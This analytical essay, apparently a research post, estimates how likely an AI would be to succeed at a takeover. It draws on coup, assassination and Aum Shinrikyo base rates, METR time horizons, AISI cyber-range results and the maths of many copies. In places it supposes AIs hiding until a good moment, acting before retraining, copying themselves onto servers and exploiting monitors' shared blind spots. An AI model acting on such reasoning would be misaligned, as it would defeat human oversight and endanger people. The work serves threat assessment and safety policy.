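The rate depends on their definitions. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military, or by other elites within the state, to remove the sitting chief executive. It succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the plotters who deposed the Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 failed, because they held power for only three. The authors call the one-week limit somewhat arbitrary, but they prefer it to asking whether the plotters got the government they wanted, because plotters nearly always claim to want democracy and nobody can check their real aims.

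Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier datasets into a list of 2,141 possible coups. They checked the doubtful ones against newspapers and other sources, and rejected about 800. In 171 of those, they found no evidence that anything had happened. In another 167, nobody had openly challenged the leader's authority, mostly because the event was only a plot or a rumour, and 153 were fighting by rebels. They also searched the news for coups that earlier researchers had missed, and found only a handful.

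The success rate was close to half in four regions: 51.5 per cent in Africa, 48.3 per cent in the Americas, 55.9 per cent in Asia and 45.8 per cent in the Middle East. In Europe it was 33.3 per cent, but with only 12 attempts there, one more success would have raised the rate to 42 per cent. Attempts became less frequent after the 1960s, but 12 of the 18 from 2003 onwards succeeded. Plotters may have become more selective, or this may be chance, since 18 tosses of a fair coin produce at least 12 heads about 12 per cent of the time.

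The near-even odds are consistent with the remark in the LessWrong post that most people with dictatorial ambitions fail, because the dataset includes only people who already held a position in the army or government and had made an open move against the leader. It leaves out ambitious people without such a position and insiders who never made a move.

Several of the dictators in the LessWrong post would not qualify either, even if the data went back far enough. Lenin led a party outside the state, so his seizure of power would count as a revolution. Hitler became chancellor legally in 1933 and then extended his powers from office, and Powell and Thyne exclude both legal changes of leader and seizures of power by the sitting executive. Only Bonaparte, a serving general when he overthrew the French government in 1799, clearly fits. Citing Lenin to show that a takeover is possible, then using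 the 50 per cent success rate from the coup data as its probability, therefore changes the reference class.

The definition of a coup can also distort the success rate. Some researchers count only coups by the armed forces. Powell and Thyne point out that civilians in government often start coups, which succeed or fail depending on whether soldiers join in. In 1962 the prime minister of Senegal, Mamadou Dia, tried to take power and failed because he couldn't win enough support in the military. Counting only military coups leaves out failures like his and makes the success rate too high.

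Powell and Thyne added an attempted coup in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced that larger updates would lead to substantial revisions. The *Coup d'État Project*, a separate list kept by the University of Illinois's Cline Center, has a wider scope. It covers 1945 to early 2026 and includes 472 realised coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies, so readers can see how the success rate changes when plots count as failures.

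| What counts as an attempt | Successes | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt attempts, 1950–2010 | 227 | 457 | 49.7% |
| The same, plus the 167 rejected events with no overt challenge | 227 | 624 | 36.4% |
| Realised and attempted coups, 1945–2026 | 472 | 880 | 53.6% |
| The same, plus 281 conspiracies | 472 | 1,161 | 40.7% |

The two projects found fairly similar success rates for overt attempts, although they used different definitions and periods. Adding known plots lowers the rate by about 13 percentage points in both. Undiscovered plots would lower it further, but no dataset can include them.

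### Assassinations

Killing a national leader is a narrower feat than taking over a country, and a lone person can attempt it. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) covers assassination attempts on all world leaders from 1875 to 2004. Roughly a fifth of the attempts killed the leader. As with coups, the rate is higher if we count only attempts that reached a later stage. It is closer to a quarter for those in which the attacker fired a weapon or set off a bomb.

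The economists Jones and Olken mainly wanted to know whether individual leaders affect the course of history, rather than how often assassination attempts succeed. This is hard to study because leaders often die or lose power as a result of other changes in the country. They therefore compared successful attempts with failed ones, assuming that chance largely decides the outcome once an attempt is under way. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall earlier than planned, about 13 minutes before Georg Elser's bomb exploded there. Jones and Olken found that, on average, the successful assassination of an autocrat led to sustained moves towards democracy.

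If chance does determine whether an attempt succeeds, successful assassins are not necessarily more skilled than unsuccessful ones. Elser spent months secretly building his bomb into a pillar and failed because Hitler's schedule changed, while many less careful attackers have succeeded. So an AI that matched a known assassin's planning ability would succeed at roughly the average rate. To do much better, it would have to control things usually left to chance, such as where the target will be. The rate also covers only the killing. Assassins rarely take over the government afterwards, and an assassination would be one of several stages in a takeover plan.

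### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the usual example of a private group that tried to kill on a large scale with chemical and biological weapons. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the group should bring about the apocalypse. On 20 March 1995 members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999).

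By Zanders's count, that attack was the third time the group had released sarin, and two of the three releases killed people. In the first, members tried to kill the leader of a rival religious movement, but their equipment malfunctioned and they contaminated themselves. The second, in Matsumoto in June 1994, killed seven people, and an eighth victim died years later.

The biological attacks, by contrast, seem to have harmed nobody. Bleek describes them in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, drawing on a long research project that he took part in at an early stage. In 1990 the group released what it believed to be botulinum toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport, Japan's parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. It tried again in 1993 against individuals and a subway station, and that year it also made the first of several releases of anthrax bacteria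 in Tokyo. If each target or release counts as an attempt, there were about a dozen biological attempts and no successes.

Bleek also writes that the group's attempts at targeted assassination with other chemical agents consistently failed. This is not quite right, because members killed a man in Osaka with the nerve agent VX in December 1994.

Leaving the targeted killings aside, Aum's success rate was two in three with sarin, zero in about a dozen with biological agents, and about 13 per cent overall. These figures count any attack that killed somebody as a success. If success means killing on the scale that Asahara wanted, the group failed every time. If the group's whole career counts as one attempt, its success rate was one in one, because it eventually carried out a mass-casualty attack. That last figure is nearly useless as a base rate, because the Tokyo attack is the reason people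 study Aum so closely.

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, stresses that the group's biological efforts failed despite its impressive resources, dedicated personnel and high motivation, and infers that mass-casualty bioterrorism may be far more difficult than many people had claimed. According to Bleek, Asahara decided that the Americans had exaggerated the threat to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

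Bleek, who is more cautious, thinks the programme faced so many obstacles that if the group had overcome one, it would probably have failed at the next. But he attributes the failure as much to the group's bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that later groups may be more competent. One group's record isn't enough to separate these explanations. Bleek knew of only one other non-state effort of the same kind, the anthrax letters sent to American journalists and politicians in 2001, which killed people. A base rate from two cases is very uncertain, and these two had quite different results.

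Even this record exists only because of unusual efforts to find the failures. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) drew on extensive interviews with leading members of the group, some of them on death row. Apparently nobody had questioned them in detail about the biological programme before. The authorities did not notice the 1990 attacks at the time. After neighbours complained about the smell from one of the anthrax releases, the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo attack. If the group had broken up in early 1994, historians might have counted none of these attempts.

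Danzig and his co-authors reached a different conclusion from Rosenau. According to Fox News's summary of their report, persistence was the key to Aum Shinrikyo's success with sarin, and even a seemingly marginal group can succeed with persistence and luck.

### Which way the gaps bias the rates

All these counts leave things out, and the omissions don't all push the rate in the same direction.

The largest gap in the data is probably plots that ended before anyone made an open move. Leaving them out makes the success rate too high for someone who is only starting to plot. If nine plots ended early for every one of Powell and Thyne's 457 attempts, the 227 successes would come from 4,570 plots, a rate of 5 per cent. Nobody knows how many plots actually ended early. For an AI, the early stages might include gaining access to important systems, recruiting helpers and avoiding notice. An analyst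 who gives an AI a 50 per cent chance because half of recorded coup attempts succeeded has assumed that it will get through those stages.

Unreported failures have the same effect. A change of national leader is easy to spot, but a failed attempt in a country with few foreign journalists may go unreported. Powell and Thyne checked for this by testing whether the events they could not confirm clustered in particular regions or decades. The share of unconfirmed events was somewhat higher in regions that Western media cover less, but the differences were not statistically significant. The test is only partly reassuring because it could not detect failures that all 14 earlier datasets had missed.

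Other errors make the rate too low. Governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression, so a researcher who counts every alleged conspiracy will include some failed plots that never existed. Powell and Thyne left plots out partly for this reason. Counts of coups also miss takeovers that happen without an open, illegal attempt. A general may persuade a president to resign, or an elected leader may gradually remove the limits on his own power. Powell and Thyne are right to treat these as separate events, but an AI that could gain control in these ways would not need to attempt anything that looked like a coup.

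When able people never try, the bias in the recorded success rate depends on why they didn't. Suppose 100 of 1,000 army officers are in a strong position and would succeed half the time, while the other 900 would succeed 5 per cent of the time. If they all know their chances and only the strong ones try, the recorded success rate is 50 per cent. If all 1,000 tried, it would be 9.5 per cent. The feat looks easier than it is when people stay out because they expect to fail.

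When capable people don't attempt a feat because they have moral objections or comfortable lives, the record of attempts makes it look harder than it would be for an expert who wanted to do it. Few skilled biologists want to kill strangers, for example, so the people who have attempted bioterrorism are probably less able than those who could have. This could matter a great deal for AI. Human experts often have careers, colleagues and families to lose. An AI might have the expertise without those ties, although its developers may have trained it to have scruples.

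Timing also raises recorded success rates. Plotters wait for a lost war, an economic crisis or a leader's absence abroad, so the record mostly describes attempts at good moments. Suppose a colonel has a 50 per cent chance of success in one month out of a hundred and a 2 per cent chance in each of the others. If he and others like him act only in the good month, the recorded rate is 50 per cent, but an attempt in a randomly chosen month would succeed about 2.5 per cent of the time. Pizarro didn't plan to arrive during a civil war, but he benefited from it, and another expedition of 168 men could not count on finding a similar opportunity.

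Which of these two rates applies to an AI depends on whether it can wait. An AI that could stay hidden indefinitely might choose its moment as well as a colonel could. If its developer was going to retrain or replace it within a year, it would have to act in whatever conditions arose that year. If there were a one in five chance of a good moment arising in time, and the AI made no attempt otherwise, the 50 per cent rate would give it a 10 per cent chance of success.

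## What capability would make the feat likely?

Suppose an analyst has counted the failures as well as possible and concludes that people as able as the known winner succeed in one attempt out of 200. An AI of the same ability, in the same position, would also have a 1 in 200 chance. How much more capable it would have to be to have an even chance depends on the *capability curve*, the relation between an actor's capability and its probability of success when other conditions stay the same.

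### How steep is the curve?

A success probability can't keep rising in a straight line, because it can't exceed 1. Statisticians therefore often work with *odds*, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A chance of 1 in 200 means odds of 1 to 199, and an even chance means odds of 1 to 1. Raising the chance from 1 in 200 to even makes success 100 times as probable and multiplies the odds by 199, or about 7.6 doublings.

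In a simple logistic model, every doubling of capability multiplies the odds by the same factor:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = (*c* / *c*₅₀)^*k*

Here *c* is the actor's capability on some scale, *c*₅₀ is the capability that gives an even chance, and *k* is the slope. Each doubling of capability multiplies the odds by 2^*k*. Plotting *s* against the number of doublings gives an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. The table starts from a winner with a 1 in 200 chance.

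| Each doubling of capability multiplies the odds by | Doublings to reach an even chance | Capability required, relative to the winner's | Doublings to reach a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13.1 | about 8,500 times | 20.3 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 199 times | 11.9 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 14 times | 5.9 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 3.8 times | 3.0 |

We can't infer which row applies from one historical success, because it is at best evidence about a single point on the curve. To find the slope, we would need success rates for at least two groups that differed in ability but faced similar conditions, and the coup datasets don't record each plotter's ability.

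A long plan whose stages all depend on the same ability has a steep curve, because gains at each stage multiply. In the ten-stage plan from the first section, raising the chance of getting through each stage from 59 to 93 per cent raises the chance of completing the plan from about 1 in 200 to about one half. The odds at each stage rise about tenfold, while the odds for the whole plan rise 199-fold. If luck mostly decides the outcome, as Jones and Olken assumed for assassination attempts already under way, extra ability adds little and the curve is nearly flat.

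The horizontal scale is also a problem. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size like degrees Celsius. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. "Fourteen times as capable as Lenin" has no clear meaning, so although the table shows how much the answer depends on the slope, it can't supply a figure for any real takeover.

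### Conditions that capability doesn't supply

Favourable conditions can raise an actor's chance of success as much as a large gain in capability would. If a lost war multiplies everyone's odds by 50, a politician with a 1 in 200 chance in peacetime has a 1 in 5 chance during the war. If each doubling of capability doubles the odds, the war has the same effect as 5.6 doublings. Someone who looks at the wartime success but ignores the war will greatly underestimate the capability required in peacetime.

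Other conditions limit the chance of success however capable the actor is. If a plan can only work when part of the army is willing to defect, and that is true one time in ten, even an actor who does everything else perfectly will succeed at most 10 per cent of the time. The logistic curve has no such limit, so it would overstate the chances of a very capable actor.

A capable AI can sometimes create a condition for success that is missing. For example, a persuasive AI might recruit allies as Cortés did, but capability may not help with timing. Anyone estimating the AI's chance of success should therefore distinguish the conditions it could create from those that would have to exist already.

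### Time horizons at 50 and 80 per cent

No one can measure the curve for takeovers, but researchers have measured parts of it for AI systems doing software work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures tasks by how long they take human experts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times in five. METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

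The two horizons can be far apart. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at the first horizon and 4 to 1 at the second, so a task had to be almost 11 times shorter for the odds to quadruple. Each halving of task length multiplied the odds by about 1.5, as in the first row of the table.

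For OpenAI's earlier GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes for tasks it could do half the time and 25 minutes for tasks it could do reliably. Opus 4.5 doubled the first horizon and added two minutes to the second. Some of this contrast is probably noise. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They found that a statistical model with one slope shared by all the AIs predicted the results better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

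Their work also shows that the curve is easy to misread. An AI with a 50 per cent horizon of five hours completes some five-hour tasks almost every time and fails others almost every time, rather than having an even chance on each. If tasks behaved as METR's curves imply, all of an AI's runs on the same task would have the same result about 60 per cent of the time, but they did so 83 per cent of the time. Averaging over the tasks makes the curve look less steep than it is for any one task.

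A historical base rate of 1 in 200 could mean that every contender had a 1 in 200 chance, or that one contender in 200 faced a situation in which success was nearly certain. In the second case, an AI that could recognise such a situation would only need to match the winner's ability, and far greater ability might not help in the other situations.

The lower end of the curve is even less trustworthy. If extended to low probabilities of success, Opus 4.5's curve would give the model a 1 in 200 chance of finishing a task that would take a person about 20 years of full-time work. This is hard to believe, and the longest tasks in the suite METR used until November 2026 took people only about 30 hours. Rare human successes lie in this untested part of the curve, where the estimate depends almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape.

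Equal steps on METR's scale don't always mean equal gains either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were about as hard for AIs as those taking 30 minutes. An AI can therefore lengthen its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### The people who failed METR's tasks

METR's human benchmark also has a gap, because it leaves out failed attempts. Typically about four software engineers attempt each task, and METR sets the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no valid timings, in some cases because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

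Suppose two engineers finish a task in four and nine hours and two others fail. The task's length is six hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times. An AI that completes the task half the time has only matched the engineers, but a reader who assumes that professionals always finish such tasks would think it had done worse. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so leaving out the failures affects how capable the models look more than how fast they are improving.

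The newest horizons are also the least certain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR published harder tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a horizon of about a human working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

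That figure presumably refers to 50 per cent reliability. If the ratio between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons is the same as it was for Opus 4.5, a 40-hour horizon at 50 per cent would mean less than four hours at 80 per cent. With GPT-5's smaller ratio, it would mean about seven hours. The 80 per cent figure would matter more to a plotter with only one chance.

METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that calls for judgment, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A coup takes a good deal of judgment about people, so a week-long time horizon on software tasks doesn't mean that an AI could manage a week of conspiracy.

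### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested something closer to a harmful feat. It builds simulated computer networks, called *cyber ranges*, and has AI models try to break into them. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. AISI reported the results in this table in 2026.

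| Range | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (a simulated industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
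| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The earlier version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. If the steps were independent and equally hard, completing 3 runs in 10 would require a success rate of 96.3 per cent at each step, and completing 6 in 10 would require 98.4 per cent, so a small gain at each step can double the success rate for a long attack. The steps are not really independent, because a model can notice an error and try something else. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on time horizons, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

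Ten runs are too few to prove that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better at The Last Ones. Two versions with true success rates near one half would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, which the earlier one never had, so a real improvement is more likely. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 runs, and AISI later reported 3 of 10. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed The Last Ones by the summer.

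AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-protected company network with no deliberately planted route in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December, AISI announced that both Astra models had solved it in every run that went to completion. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about reliability, because a model that succeeds 78 per cent of the time would succeed in 12 runs out of 12 about once in 20.

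AISI's conditions favoured the attacker, mainly because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error let the models start from a better position than AISI intended (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). But better tools or a human assistant could improve the results, which AISI called "a floor, not a ceiling" in a blog post quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

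Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. That share depends on the networks as well as the models, so the rate in Zero Energy can't be assumed to hold for attacks in general.

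Results from the security company Irregular show how much the slope varies between tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges involving real software and hardware. Success rose from 14 to 63 per cent on the easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on the medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on the hard ones. The odds of success rose about tenfold on the easy challenges but only two- to threefold on the others. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges, but on Zero Energy the success rate rose from zero to 100 per cent of completed runs. An analyst who knew only GPT-5.6 Sol's results could not have predicted this pattern, because its success rates were almost the same on the easy, medium and hard challenges.

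### Novices, experts and research teams

AI companies' safety frameworks often describe dangerous capability by comparison with people. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reached the "High" biological threshold if it gave novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known threats. The "Critical" threshold included enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy referred at one level to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and at a higher level to state programmes with expert teams. For AI research, its test was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher.

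None of these descriptions includes a success rate. If a model's help raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the help is substantial, but the novice still nearly always fails. Expert-level skill doesn't guarantee success either, as the failure of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme suggests.

The wording for autonomous attacks also doesn't specify a success rate. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* summarises OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold as the ability to find unknown vulnerabilities and build working exploits against well-defended systems, largely without help. OpenAI says Astra has crossed it. A model would fit this description whether it succeeded against one such system in 50 or nearly all of them.

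Thresholds for AI research are sometimes more precise, stating a rate of progress that gives outsiders something to check. Anthropic's 2025 policy defined a "dramatic acceleration" as two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in a single year. In late 2026 METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, a different baseline from the policy's. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the threshold appears to "have already been crossed".

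AISI's cyber tests combine a human comparison with a success rate. AISI sorts tasks by the experience a person would need, then reports how often models complete them. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from less than 10 per cent two years earlier. A framework could also give a success rate for tasks that would require a novice or a research team, provided it specified what resources those people had and how many attempts they could make.

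### First success, even odds or high reliability?

The speed of AI progress is the main argument for acting at the first success. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, and about a year later AISI found that Mythos Preview completed 73 per cent of them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the 80 per cent horizon for cyber tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. If safeguards take a year to build, a developer who waits for even odds of success may start too late.

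Zero Energy suggests that even the first success can come too late to serve as a warning. The model before Astra never solved it and Astra always did, so a rule triggered by the first success would have taken effect at the same time as one triggered by a 50% success rate. Partial progress, such as the number of steps a model completes before it fails, may give earlier warning. An early threshold may also be justified when a single success would do enormous and irreversible harm. Lewis makes a related point that any success rate above zero at producing scientific breakthroughs would be transformative.

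But the examples of rapid progress are also selected for success. People hear much more about tests that models suddenly solve than about those on which they stay near zero, like Irregular's elite challenges. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal data show slower growth on real work. The length of task that its models could complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

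Critics of the time horizons also doubt that the tests show what a model could do against an opponent. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls a 50 per cent success rate a low bar that doesn't address reliability. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR's tasks involve no other agents and rarely punish mistakes. A programmer can run the code again after an error, but a failed conspirator may be in prison, so both objections matter more for a takeover than for ordinary programming.

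Treating the first success as if it showed even odds could overstate the danger of a single attempt a hundredfold. If an AI has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a disaster, the expected harm is 1 per cent of what it would be at even odds. That may still be intolerable if the disaster is severe enough, but a government deciding whether to shut down a hospital's AI system should know whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 200 or 1 in 2.

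A first success is therefore a good reason to start preparing safeguards and to measure the success rate properly, since nobody knows how quickly that rate will rise as capability improves. Deciding whether to take drastic emergency measures requires an estimate of how likely the next attempt is to succeed under real conditions and how much harm it would do. Waiting for high reliability would be too late for either purpose. That threshold is useful mainly for predicting what an AI would risk if it had only one chance and a lot to lose by failing.

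## When do many copies make a low success rate unimportant?

An AI that can try only once needs a reliable plan, but many copies of it can use a less reliable one, because a plan that usually fails may still work for one of them. If *n* attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*, the same formula that applied to human contenders in the second section.

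If *s* is 0.01, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, which leaves a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Rearranging the formula gives the number of attempts needed for any target probability *P*:

*n* = ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *s*)

For an even chance when *s* is 0.005, this gives 138.3, so an AI would need 139 attempts.

| Success probability per attempt (*s*) | Attempts for an even chance | Attempts for a 95 per cent chance |
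|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.005 | 139 | 598 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 6,932 | 29,956 |

In the previous section's logistic model, an actor with a 1 in 200 chance of success needed about 2 to 13 doublings of capability to have an even chance in a single attempt. Increasing the number of attempts from one to 139 takes about seven doublings, which can be cheap. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy network took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 139 runs would cost about $23,000.

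### Why a human success counts for more when the AI can be copied

A human success shows that *s* is above zero for someone of that ability in those conditions. A person who tries once will almost certainly fail whether *s* is zero or 1 in 200. But an AI that can make 1,000 independent attempts has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once if *s* is 1 in 200, and no chance if it is zero.

The success still doesn't show how far above zero *s* is. If *s* were one in a billion, 1,000 attempts would have only a one in a million chance of producing a success. Counting the human attempts helps to estimate *s*. If 1,000 people tried and one succeeded, 1,000 attempts by equally able copies in similar conditions would produce one success on average, and at least one about 63 per cent of the time. This estimate uses the results of everyone who tried, including those who failed.

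One success may also be enough for all the copies if they share a goal, whereas another revolutionary's victory would not have put Lenin in power. However, copies with different instructions may pursue different goals, and AIs from rival companies may compete.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, estimated how many copies of an AI might run at once in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. Training a model takes far more computing than running it. Drawing on a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that the first AI able to do any job a person could do remotely would take about 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or it could run several hundred million copies for a year. That many copies would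 equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. These inputs are rough, but if running the model took 100 times as much computing, there would still be about 3 million copies, more than the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces.

In the formula, *n* should be 1 rather than 300 million, because Karnofsky imagines the copies as one population that mostly behaves well while it waits for a chance to act together, much as rebels avoid "isolated, doomed attacks" on their government. This single attempt would be dangerous because its enormous resources would make *s* high. Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate so that he can explore what would follow, and he thinks a population that large could probably protect itself from being switched off. He comes closer to repeated attempts when he considers a world that runs few AIs. Any one of them might then break into some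 servers, copy itself and earn money to rent more servers, so each would be a separate source of danger.

### When the copies share a weakness

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and identical copies using the same method are unlikely to be. Suppose the method has a 5 per cent chance of being workable. If it is workable, each attempt succeeds 20 per cent of the time. If it isn't, perhaps because the defenders have already closed the gap it relies on, every attempt fails. The average success rate is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 per cent, as before. But the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is now:

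0.05 × (1 − 0.80^100) ≈ 0.05

| Attempts | Chance of a success if independent | Chance of a success with the shared method | Effective number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 63% | 5.0% | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 5.0% | 5.1 |

In both cases, 100 attempts produce one success on average. But with the shared method, all 100 attempts fail 19 times out of 20, and about 20 succeed the other time. If the AI needs only one success, the rest add nothing. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, proves the general rule. When attempts depend on a shared condition but are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one success is never higher than it would be for fully independent attempts with the same average success rate, and the chance that every attempt succeeds is never lower.

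The *effective number of attempts* is the number of independent attempts that would give the same chance of at least one success. We find it by substituting the true chance of at least one success for *P* in the formula for *n*. The 100 attempts with the shared method are equivalent to about five independent ones, and the next 900 add almost nothing.

*UpSkill* (2026) gives an approximate formula, similar to one used in survey statistics. If the results of any two attempts have correlation *ρ*, then *k* attempts are equivalent to roughly *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. In the example, *ρ* is about 0.19, so the formula gives 5.0 for 100 attempts. *UpSkill* calls the adjustment crude, and it can be badly wrong because the correlation doesn't fully describe how attempts depend on one another. If the chance of success varied smoothly between situations, following a beta distribution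 with the same average and correlation, 100 attempts would have about a 13 per cent chance of producing at least one success, which is equivalent to 14 independent attempts.

A low success rate *s* stops mattering when the effective number of attempts is several times larger than 1/*s*. In the example, 1/*s* is 100 and the effective number of attempts never exceeds about five, so no number of copies would be enough.

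### What changes the effective number

Varying the plans can help far more than adding copies. Suppose the 100 copies are split evenly among ten unrelated methods, each with a 5 per cent chance of being workable. The chance of at least one success rises from 5 to 37 per cent. With 100 unrelated methods and one attempt at each, it returns to 63 per cent. But methods that look different may fail for the same reason. For example, ten ways of deceiving one employee all fail if a second employee must approve every payment.

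Trying different targets helps when success against any one of them is enough. An AI that needs servers somewhere can try thousands of companies, some of which will be careless, but an AI that needs to control a particular government faces the same army and police each time.

Using models from several companies should help too, but probably by less than the number of companies suggests. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since all sensible forecasters err in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.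 *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

None of these papers measured attacks, so their correlations can't be used directly in the shortcut formula. Shared mistakes could also help an attacker. If an AI monitor has the same blind spots as the AI it watches, it may miss that AI's attacks, which would make every attempt more likely to succeed.

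Copies of a single model can be very alike. *Bank-World* (2026) gave models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, a Claude Opus model never fully passed eight of the tasks and passed six others every time. The paper's figures imply that it passed at least 32 per cent of its attempts. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have failed every attempt on only about one task. A Gemini model passed no task on all eight attempts, but it passed 19 at least once, against 17 for Opus, so it was slightly better for somebody who needed only one success.

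Zero Energy was an extreme case. Each model either always failed or always succeeded, so a second attempt hardly improved on the first.

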